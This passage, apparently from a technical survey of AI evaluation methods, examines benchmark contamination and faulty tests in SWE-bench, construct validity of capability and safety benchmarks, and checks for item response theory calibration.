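In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail. Another problem describes one bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

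The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so it would have had about 3 points left to gain, rather than 19.

The two faults also interact. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning identified approximately which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score had gained in the previous six months. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses, but a model that has memorized the original repair has a clear advantage when the description leaves out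 what the tests require.

Earlier reviewers had underestimated how many of the problems were faulty. In June 2025 Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 invalid. They judged strictly to get an upper limit, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. But they did rate the risk of contamination as high, because nearly half the problems came from one popular project, Django.

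Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", reports that scores rose significantly on the same problems after Epoch AI upgraded the tools, computing environment and limits it gives to models in February 2026. That change would confuse any comparison over time. Brand and Denain report that one version of DeepSeek's R1 solved 33% of the problems with Epoch AI's earlier tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with different ones. If evaluators had used the better tools for an old test and the worse ones for a new test, they could have mistaken that gap of almost 25 points for overfitting.

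### New problems with the old fault

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Its contamination check had found fewer and milder leaks in that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit that led the company to withdraw the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems, and AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public part). A separate review with five engineers per problem found 249 broken (34.1%). Many had the same faults as problems in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that required unstated details. Others had tests that incomplete repairs could pass.

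The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 problems. By the engineers' count only 482 problems were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests were the main fault in about 69 problems, which leaves at least 36 passes on problems with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. The agents' lower count leaves at least 26. The score alone doesn't show whether the model remembered those repairs or guessed the project's conventions, or whether the reviewers were too harsh.

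Newer problems reduced leakage, but their tests were still bad because the problems came from the same kind of source. Programmers write tests to check their own repair, and they may have settled much of what they want in discussions that the model never sees. This is the clearest case showing that replacing old problems with new ones doesn't fully fix a benchmark, and that a low score on new problems can underestimate a model. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write problems specifically for evaluation.

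### A design that separates the explanations

Evaluators need to vary leakage and bad tests independently to separate their effects. Suppose a model can properly repair 70% of the problems in both an old and a new benchmark, and a fifth of the problems in each have faulty tests. The invented scores below also assume that the model remembers some of the old repairs.

| | Sound tests (80% of problems) | Faulty tests (20%) | Overall score |
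|---|---|---|---|
| Old public problems | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| New problems | 70% | 10% | 58% |

The overall score falls by 14 points. The new benchmark would put the model's ability at 58%, while the old one with only its faulty tests removed would put it at 80%. New problems with sound tests would measure that ability correctly. Memorization helps most when the tests require something the problem description omits, so evaluators should keep the faulty old problems to detect leaks but exclude them from the main score.

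The comparison still assumes that the two sets are equally hard. Evaluators can check this with models trained before the old benchmark appeared, as in the earlier linking example. Testing people is a useful second check, but it can miss a difference in difficulty that affects models. When Recht and colleagues tested people on CIFAR-10, the new images that models most often misclassified were not significantly harder for people.

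When evaluators match old and new items on some measurement, they should choose the items using one group of raters and check the match using another. Engstrom and colleagues tried this on the original ImageNet data and found that the ratings used to choose the new images overstated their selection frequency by two to three points. Evaluators should also run every model on both sets with the same tools, limits and scoring program.

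Both test sets also have to be large enough. With 400 sound problems in each, the margin of error on the difference between scores of 80% and 70% is about 6 points. With 100 in each, it is about 12 points, so a ten-point drop caused by a leak could be mistaken for chance.

Outsiders can rarely do all this with the information that benchmark owners publish. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Epoch AI has begun to do part of this work from outside. Its Benchmark Reviews, which Elliot Stewart announced in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, 2026, rate each benchmark as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge.

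## Whether benchmarks measure what their names say

Newly written problems with sound tests can show how well a model handles a certain kind of item, but not whether "reasoning" or "bias" is the right name for what those items measure. Psychologists check such names with convergent and discriminant evidence from many tests at once.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For example, evaluators could test many models' knowledge and their readiness to refuse harmful requests, measuring each trait with multiple-choice questions and with written answers that an AI judge grades.

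| | Knowledge, multiple choice | Knowledge, written | Refusal, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, written | 0.70 | | |
| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Refusal, written | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The two knowledge tests correlate at 0.70 and the two refusal tests at 0.65 despite their different formats, which is convergent evidence. Knowledge tests correlate less with refusal tests, which is discriminant evidence. But those correlations are 0.35 to 0.40 when the tests share a format and only 0.10 when they don't. This difference is a method effect, since some models are better at multiple choice.

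Suppose instead that the 0.70 and 0.65 were both 0.20, and the 0.40 and 0.35 were both 0.80. The tests would then measure how well models handle each format, and the names "knowledge" and "refusal" would be misleading. Someone who saw only the two multiple-choice tests might conclude that knowledgeable models are also cautious.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell built a matrix of this kind from their five safety benchmarks, with harm categories as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. For each category, they measured how closely the benchmarks agreed in ranking 13 models. They compared that agreement with how closely the category's ranking matched the rankings for other categories in the same benchmark.

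| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

A category passes Campbell and Fiske's test if the first number is higher. Four of the ten categories passed, but none by more than 0.03, which means little with 13 models. The failures for privacy, political campaigning and hate were much larger. In those categories, a model's rank depended more on the benchmark than on the harm. Many of the disputed prompts fell in a grey area, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scoring procedures penalised any substantive explanation, while others penalised only step-by-step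 harmful detail.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Most benchmarks don't form such a neat grid, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They labeled each benchmark by what its creators said it measured, giving similar descriptions the same label. For example, one paper's "safety discrimination capabilities" and another's "content safety" both became "safety detection". This produced four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety labels, including refusal, bias and privacy.

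Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they could not trust. On four, the best models scored almost the same as the median model, and on the rest, scores depended too much on following an output format. For bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, the researchers asked models for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items required a two-step route such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

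The researchers calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly well, but many pairs of refusal, safety-detection and bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety.

Leaving out summarization, benchmarks with the same capability label agreed no more closely than benchmarks with different labels. The two summarization benchmarks did agree more closely with each other than with the others, but both use ROUGE-2, a score that counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, and none of the other capability benchmarks do. Their closer agreement could therefore be a method effect.

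Two benchmarks can produce similar rankings for different reasons, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. They could do this for the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items:

1. Pool the answers to two benchmarks and hide a fifth of them.
2. Fit a Rasch model that gives each language model one ability for both benchmarks, and predict the hidden answers.
3. Fit a separate ability for each benchmark, and predict them again.
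4. Compare the two sets of predictions by AUC, the chance that a right answer received a higher predicted probability than a wrong one.

If separate abilities hardly improve the predictions, one ability describes both benchmarks about equally well.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
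| Same capability label, all labels | 0.012 |
| Same safety label, all labels | 0.032 |

Treating two benchmarks as measures of separate abilities helped less for a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. This suggests that a high score on a reasoning benchmark is hardly more informative about reasoning than about knowledge.

The researchers repeated their main analyses on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Eight of nine results held in both groups, and the gap between capability and safety benchmarks grew from 0.21 to 0.38. The newer group does not include the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact correlations may have changed.

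### Why safety benchmarks may disagree

Weak correlations do not prove that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. Some safety concepts may be similar. Two of the benchmarks labelled "privacy" test quite different things, so a model could easily be good at one and bad at the other. ConfAIde compares models' ratings of how sensitive information is with people's ratings, and PersonalInfoLeak tests whether models reveal email addresses.

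*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) calls cross-benchmark validity "ill-posed" for safety, because the benchmarks target different kinds of harm rather than a single competence. This is a reasonable defence of the individual benchmarks, but it doesn't justify their broad names. If privacy consists of several unrelated behaviours, a good score on one is no evidence about the others, and a developer who reports only that score should name the behaviour tested.

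Noise also weakens correlations. Two tests that measure exactly the same thing will correlate at only about 0.5 if each correlates at 0.5 with a repeat of itself. The problem is especially likely with tests that nearly every model passes, because a few answers can change the ranking. Desai and colleagues removed the worst cases, but their analysis could still include a benchmark whose best model led the median model by only six points out of 100.

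### Refusal and over-refusal

The safety labels "refusal" and "over-refusal" did correspond to different abilities. Refusal benchmarks reward models for declining harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks reward them for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The average correlation between the two kinds was −0.42, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. In the item-level test, allowing separate abilities for a refusal benchmark and an over-refusal benchmark improved the predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pairing of labels. The gain was only 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks.

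The size of that gain may partly reflect the direction in which the tests are scored. A Rasch model with one ability can't describe two tests on which scores move in opposite directions, so separate abilities would help even if a single tendency to refuse drove both scores. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks to avoid this problem, but they don't mention doing so for over-refusal.

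A larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), found that a single tendency does explain much of the pattern. It analysed eight safety benchmarks, using 134 models for this part of the work. Models' abilities on two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89, and both correlated with an over-refusal benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.77 and −0.67. The researchers describe all three as measures of "refusal strictness", with OR-Bench-Hard measuring it in reverse.

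Evaluators still need both scores, because the correlation is far from −1 and some models handle both kinds of request better than others.

### Shared format and shared concept

Desai and colleagues then asked whether benchmarks agree because they measure the same concept or because they have the same format. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they predicted the correlation between each pair from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept, when they distinguished multiple choice, written answers scored by exact matching, and written answers scored by an AI judge. When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by an AI judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

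In this comparison, however, format and concept overlap heavily. Every benchmark with an AI judge tests refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks use an AI judge. A difference between refusal and the other two concepts would therefore be hard to tell from an effect of the judge. The one exception, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, did group with other multiple-choice benchmarks, as expected from a method effect, but it is only one case. Switching to a different judge on four benchmarks hardly changed the results, which rules out a quirk of one judge but doesn't remove the overlap.

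The results on bias are stronger evidence, because several benchmarks test bias against more than one group. If gender bias is a single property, a model's gender scores on two benchmarks should agree more closely than its gender and race scores on one benchmark. Instead, scores for different groups from the same benchmark had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores for the same group from different benchmarks.

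Scoring methods may also have shaped the results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. They found that three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the differences between models, compared with 47% for one factor. But all the benchmarks in the strictness group used language models as judges, while the two in the contextual-harm group, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, were the only ones scored by searching for set phrases. Researchers could rescore the same answers with a language model to test whether the contextual-harm factor reflects a kind of harm or a kind of scoring.

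### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) is a clear example of a benchmark whose name may not match what it measures. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype about men or because it misinterprets the text, so that choice doesn't necessarily show bias.

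Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. AI companies rely on this score, and BBQ was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The comparison is weak evidence, because the bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that almost any test related to general ability might correlate more strongly with reasoning than with them. But two other studies reached the same conclusion by different methods. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 older models and found that BBQ grouped with mathematics and other reasoning tasks. BenchMIRT, which Ai2 released in September 2026, found the same pattern in individual questions.

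BenchMIRT uses a version of item response theory that gives each model several abilities instead of one. Ai2 fitted it to results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten come from a safety suite, but Ai2 fitted BenchMIRT without these labels. Two main dimensions emerged, which matched safety and general reasoning, and they reappeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis. BBQ aligned much more strongly with reasoning than with safety.

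With only these two dimensions, BenchMIRT could show that BBQ was closer to reasoning than to safety, but it could not isolate bias. The two studies therefore support only the conclusion that a low accuracy score on BBQ may reflect poor reasoning, and that a rising score may reflect nothing more than better reading comprehension. This finding about accuracy may not apply to BBQ's separate bias score.

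### Safety scores that depend on capability

Other safety benchmarks also overlap with capability. Desai and colleagues found that scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks tracked capability scores slightly more closely than they tracked scores for other safety concepts. The average difference was only 0.04, so the safety labels did little to separate these benchmarks from capability benchmarks. The overlap is unsurprising for ethics, since the ETHICS benchmark explicitly tests knowledge of moral concepts.

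On some benchmarks, more capable models look less safe. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ai2's version counts a wrong answer or a refusal as safe, and models with stronger general reasoning got lower safety scores on it. A high safety score can therefore come from ignorance or from caution. When Desai and colleagues ran WMDP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions and their scoring program recorded the refusals as wrong answers, so the model's low rate of right answers is weak evidence of what it knows.

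A single benchmark can also combine several behaviours. HarmBench includes direct requests for help with crimes, requests with extra context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Ai2 found that the copyright questions were much less closely related to safety than the others. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested 81 models on HarmBench and compared how well different statistical models predicted hidden answers, using log-loss (lower is better). The best statistical model with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for one with separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests.

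Stewart and colleagues conclude that HarmBench's total score does not isolate a single tendency to refuse. The fit also depended heavily on the choice of curve. Allowing very weak models some chance of passing each item reduced the simplest one-ability version's log-loss from 0.470 to 0.322. The three-ability version had an even lower log-loss without that allowance, but it beat the best one-ability version by much less than it beat the simplest one.

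### Whether the general factor is an ability

Capability benchmarks have the opposite problem, since their results agree almost regardless of subject. In human testing, psychologists explain a similar pattern by a general factor of intelligence. Three studies, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reviews, found something like it in language models:

| Study | Models | Main result |
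|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | Three factors; the largest correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | One factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | One component explained about 80% of the variation |

Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability". They had hoped to divide the benchmarks according to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben recommends as a starting point, but could not find an acceptable fit.

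Ryan Kearns, whose thesis reviews these studies, argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. People have no equivalent of a parameter count that predicts their scores on most tests, so methods designed for people don't account for one. Researchers who use ordinary factor analysis may therefore mistake the effect of size for an ability.

Kearns therefore combined factor analysis with scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size or training. For one language model, a simplified form of the resulting *structured capabilities model* is

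$$y_i = \sum_k L_{ik} F_k + e_i \qquad F_k = w_k \log n + u_k$$

Here $y_i$ is the score on task *i*, adjusted for guessing and for the S-shaped relationship between ability and scores. $F_k$ is one of the model's capabilities, and $L_{ik}$ is how much the task depends on it. The second equation splits each capability into a part that depends on the number of parameters *n* and a remainder $u_k$. The error $e_i$ covers quirks of a single task, such as confusing instructions.

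Ordinary factor analysis uses only the first equation, so it ignores size. The scaling-law method of Ruan and colleagues uses the scale of training but has no $e_i$. It extracts capabilities by principal component analysis, which treats all variation in the scores as meaningful, including variation caused by badly worded tasks.

Kearns fitted the model to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems, and found three main capabilities. The first to appear as models get larger was most important for simple counting and parsing. The next mattered for tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the last for tracking objects through many steps.

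On the adjusted scores, adding model size improved the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). Two standard measures of overall fit became slightly worse. Size clearly helps to explain the scores, but that doesn't mean the general factor is only size. The share of common variation that each factor explained suggests another reason for the change:

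| Version | Largest factor | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, without size | 72% | 16% | at most 12% |
| Adjusted scores, without size | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Adjusted scores, with size | 41% | 36% | 14% |

The dominant factor split into several when Kearns adjusted the scores, before size entered the model. The new factors could also correlate with one another, so a general factor may still underlie them, as it does in the human theory.

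Other results in the thesis are also evidence against a simple link to size. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts. In Ilić and Gignac's study, size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor. Models of the same size can differ greatly in their training data and methods, so parameter count is a crude measure of what developers put into them.

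Kearns's prediction test supports the same conclusion. He hid one task at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.561 for model size alone. Results on other tasks therefore predicted these scores much better than model size did.

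The structured model's lead over Ruan and colleagues' method is less convincing. Kearns reports that the lead was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). About 70% of the average difference came from one task, which involved ordering events in time. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if the methods were equally good, there would still be a more than one-in-three chance that one or the other would do better on at least 12.

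### Training that improves everything at once

A general factor could also reflect how developers work. Among children aged four to twelve, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but measuring height does not test vocabulary. Similarly, a developer with more computing power and better data usually improves a model's knowledge and reasoning together. Tests of the two could then rank models almost identically even if each test measured exactly the ability it is named for.

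This is the best reply to the finding that knowledge and reasoning benchmarks don't separate. Suppose that a knowledge test and a reasoning test correlate at 0.80 with each other, and each correlates at 0.85 with a measure of overall training. Among models with equal training, the correlation would be

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.85^2}{1 - 0.85^2} \approx 0.28$$

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for such a dominant dimension, and suggest removing it statistically in future work. But if reasoning is one of the main reasons some models do better at everything, removing general performance would also remove much of what reasoning contributes to the scores.

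Safety benchmarks provide a contrast because developers often have to trade one kind of safety against another. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that small models' safety results varied strongly between benchmark suites and did not rise or fall steadily with size. Refusal and over-refusal scores may separate so clearly because developers can easily make a model stricter, which moves the two scores in opposite directions.

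GPT-6 Astra's differing ranks in mathematics and software engineering suggest that capabilities can also vary separately. A more direct test would be to train some copies of a model on new facts and others on logic problems that need no new facts, then run the same benchmarks on all of them. If the benchmarks measure what they are named for, the first group should improve mainly on the knowledge tests and the second mainly on the reasoning tests.

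## How item calibration is checked and where it fails

Software can fit item response curves to almost any table of right and wrong answers, and it will output an ability estimate for every model even if the curves describe the data badly. Adaptive tests, capability indexes and the comparisons of benchmarks in the previous section all depend on these curves. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the curves predict new answers, whether each item fits its curve, whether a single ability is enough to explain the answers, how precise the item estimates are, and whether each item is equally hard for all models of the same ability.

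### Predicting hidden answers

The most direct check is to hide some of the answers, fit the curves to the rest, and predict the hidden ones. Land and Bikel hid a random 10% of the answers in their table. The log-loss of their predictions was 0.271, compared with 0.339 when predicting from each item's overall success rate and 0.427 when using one success rate for the whole table. The curves typically gave a probability of 76% to the answer that occurred, compared with 71% and 65% for the simpler methods. Predictions were worst on the parts of the data with the most suspected errors in the answer key.

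This test is fairly easy, because the table still contains other answers from the same model and other answers to the same item. Predicting the results of a model that played no part in the calibration is harder. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026), researchers estimated Rasch difficulties from one group of models, then predicted a new model's full score from its answers to a few of the questions. On LegalBench, MedQA and MATH, this did about as well as, or better than, using the new model's percentage on those few questions. On WMT-14, a translation benchmark, it did much worse than every other method. The Rasch model may have failed there because it is designed for right-or-wrong answers, while the quality of translations is usually a matter of degree.

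### Whether each item fits its curve

Good predictions on average can hide bad items. A common measure of fit for a single item is infit, which compares the actual squared errors of the predictions with the errors that the curve leads evaluators to expect:

$$\text{infit} = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - P_i)^2}{\sum_i P_i(1 - P_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if model *i* got the item right and 0 if not, and $P_i$ is its predicted chance of success. The expected value is 1. Suppose 100 strong models each have a predicted chance of 80% on an item, and 100 weak models each have one of 20%.

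| What happens | Strong models right | Weak models right | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers match the predictions | 80% | 20% | 1.00 |
| The item separates the groups perfectly | 100% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Success has nothing to do with ability | 50% | 50% | 2.13 |
| Weak models do better than strong ones | 20% | 80% | 3.25 |

A low value means answers are more predictable than they should be, and a high value means they are less predictable. When weak models do better than strong ones on an item, the most obvious explanation is an error in the answer key.

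### Finding wrong answer keys

Land and Bikel designed their audit to find this reversed pattern. Their 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, answered 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks have factual answers, while others ask which of several responses is best. For each item, they compared the best-fitting curve that rises towards certain success (*d* = 1) with the best-fitting one that falls towards certain failure (*d* = 0):

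$$\Delta \ell = \ell(d = 0) - \ell(d = 1)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how probable a curve makes the observed answers. Suppose that the key agrees with 60% of the weaker half of the models but only 10% of the stronger half. A falling curve can match both rates, which gives an average log-likelihood of about −0.50. A rising curve can do no better than stay nearly flat at 35%, which gives about −0.65. The difference is about 0.15, and any positive value flags the item for review.

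One real item with a value of 0.158 is about business etiquette in Japan. The preferred response in its key includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

The method flagged 874 items. Of the 100 most suspicious, 98% had wrong keys, as did 95% of the top 200. These percentages exclude items with no single best answer. Of all 874, 81% had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of unflagged items. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key, reached 91.5% in the top 200, so most of the useful information came from disagreement among strong models.

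The reference labels behind these figures came from GPT-5.4, since Land and Bikel considered it impractical for people to review some 20,000 items. The model read each item, along with up to three models' arguments for the key and up to three for the leading alternative, and then gave a verdict. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel. Removing its answers hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but this does not rule out a mistake that many strong models share. When Land and Bikel reviewed the top items themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 had detected many real errors but had sometimes accepted the key when the question had no clear answer.

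Land and Bikel's method can flag items whose answer keys are correct. It flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond items, though Land and Bikel assumed that all the keys were right because experts had written and checked the questions. On these six, weak models seem to guess almost at random, while stronger models agree on a tempting wrong answer. The method also cannot assess items on which every model gives the same answer. Land and Bikel separately inspected 27 items that every ordinary language model in the panel had got wrong.

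The errors came mostly from how designers built the benchmarks. Some copied faulty labels from older datasets. Others used mechanical rules, such as marking a response correct because it met a formatting requirement. The audit flagged 32% of the items in one difficult chat section of RM-Bench, compared with less than 1% in the multiple-choice version of GSM8K.

Land and Bikel also looked for models that agreed with the wrong keys. Their panel included six reward models, which score other models' responses, usually to guide training. One of these, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the suspect keys on preference benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. On factual questions, it behaved like the others. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public preference data, which may overlap with the benchmarks' sources. They may also have chosen data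 or designs that did well on these benchmarks, or the model may have learned the same faulty rule that produced the labels, such as a preference for longer answers. The answers alone cannot show which of these explains the agreement, and the developers have not released the training data.

### Whether one ability is enough

If a single ability explains the answers to a test, items should be correlated only because they all depend on it. Takayama and Shimizu checked this for each subject in MMLU using principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for the most variation, in order from strongest to weakest. One strong pattern followed by much weaker ones suggests a single ability.

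| Subject | Variation explained by the largest pattern | Largest pattern compared with the next | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school psychology | 64% | 12.7 times | 1.87 |
| Abstract algebra | 26% | 1.7 times | 0.17 |
| High school mathematics | 21% | 1.9 times | 0.16 |

A single scale describes psychology far better than it describes mathematics, but this does not show that mathematics requires several abilities. In most of these data, models had to choose an option without working through the problem, so weak correlations could also mean that many models were close to guessing. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero, meaning that success on them did not rise with ability.

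Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible ability structures using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They preferred one with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. It predicted hidden answers with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a structure with a single ability. A more flexible version let the separate abilities correlate. It fitted the observed correlations slightly better, but its AUC was only 0.77, so evaluators who chose by fit alone would have picked a structure that predicted much worse.

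Some pairs of items were more closely related than even the preferred structure could explain. Such pairs make a test look more precise than it is. If 100 items were 50 pairs of duplicates, they would provide only as much information as 50 items, and a reported standard error of 0.20 should be 0.28.

The choice of structure also affects which models rank highest. Hardy and colleagues rescored the models on the general ability, adjusting for model size, type and contributor. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed in the top 10%, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

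### Too few test takers, and too many relatives

Benchmarks usually have far more questions than models tested on them. Adding questions makes the estimate of a model's ability more precise, but a question's difficulty can be estimated more precisely only by testing more models. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item estimates was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models.

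Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. Classical estimation methods sometimes could not handle benchmarks this large. Faster methods could, but their item estimates and rankings were unreliable when there were few models or when the models' abilities were clustered or otherwise unusually distributed. According to the summary of these results in *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), 30 test takers were too few to recover the item parameters well.

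Jiang and colleagues recommend a check that any evaluator can run:

1. Fit the item curves to the real answers.
2. Treat the estimates as if they were true, and use them to simulate a new table of answers from the same number of models.
3. Fit the curves again to the simulated answers.
4. Compare the new estimates with the ones used in the simulation.

If the two sets differ widely, the real estimates are probably no better. Some uses need less precision than others. In Land and Bikel's audit, for example, 97% of the top 100 items still had wrong answer keys when the audit used 57 models instead of 114. The figure fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

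A more common check, dropping one model and re-estimating the difficulties, is too easy to pass. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that difficulties estimated from 12 models correlated on average at 0.97 or more with estimates made after dropping any one of them. But the two sets of estimates share 11 models, so even if all 12 had answered by coin toss, the number of right answers per item would correlate at about 0.96 before and after dropping one. Splitting the models into two groups of six and calibrating each separately would be a much harder test.

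Many models are also close relatives. Hardy and colleagues point out that leaderboard entries are often fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so their answers are not independent. Suppose that 100 models belong to ten families of ten, and that on any item the unexplained parts of relatives' answers correlate at 0.5. The 100 models then provide only as much information about the item's difficulty as

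$$\frac{100}{1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 18$$

unrelated ones. A standard error of 0.20 would really be about 0.47. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by excluding models until no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more, but they acknowledge that they still had fewer than 114 independent test takers.

Newer models may also have seen the items in training, which distorts the calibration for models that have not. Suppose every model has an ability of 1 and an item has a difficulty of 2, so a model that has not seen the item has a 27% chance of answering correctly. If half of the models have memorised the answer, the overall success rate is 63%, and the item's estimated difficulty falls to about 0.45. On a test made up of such items, a model that had seen none of them would still score 27%, so its estimated ability would be about −0.55, more than one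 and a half units too low.

### Using probabilities as well as answers

Since developers cannot quickly produce hundreds of unrelated models, Takayama and Shimizu tried to get more information from each one. On a multiple-choice question, some models reveal the probability they assign to each option. If a model gives 70% to the right option, their method, fractional-response item response theory, counts the answer as 70% right and 30% wrong. In the calculation, the contribution of that answer is

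$$q \log \mu + (1 - q)\log(1 - \mu)$$

where *q* is the probability the model gave to the right option and *μ* is the value predicted from its ability and the item's properties. For an ordinary answer, *q* is simply 1 or 0, so both kinds of data can go into one calibration.

Takayama and Shimizu simulated adding models to a set of 100 with right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. When they started instead with 100 models with probabilities, adding some with right-or-wrong answers at first made the item estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier right-or-wrong data equal weight.

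In the simulations, right-or-wrong answers and probabilities have the same average for a given ability, but this can easily be false for real models. For example, a model that gives 60% to the right option on every question has an average probability of 60%, but it gets every question right if it always chooses its most probable option. Among 22 models that appeared in both of their data sources, Takayama and Shimizu found that ability estimates from right-or-wrong answers tended to be higher than those from probabilities. Much of the gap in average scores disappeared when they converted the probabilities into choices, but differences remained for particular models and subjects.

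The method is hardest to use where evaluators most need it, because some companies do not reveal the probabilities their models assign to answer options, and models that reason before answering have no simple probability for each option. The method also does not make related models independent.

### Items that favour one model family

Even with plenty of models, an item may be easier for one family than for another. A difference in success rates alone does not show this, because one family may simply be better. Evaluators have to compare models of equal ability, as measured by the other items. In this invented example, an item has a difficulty of 0 for family A and 1 for family B:

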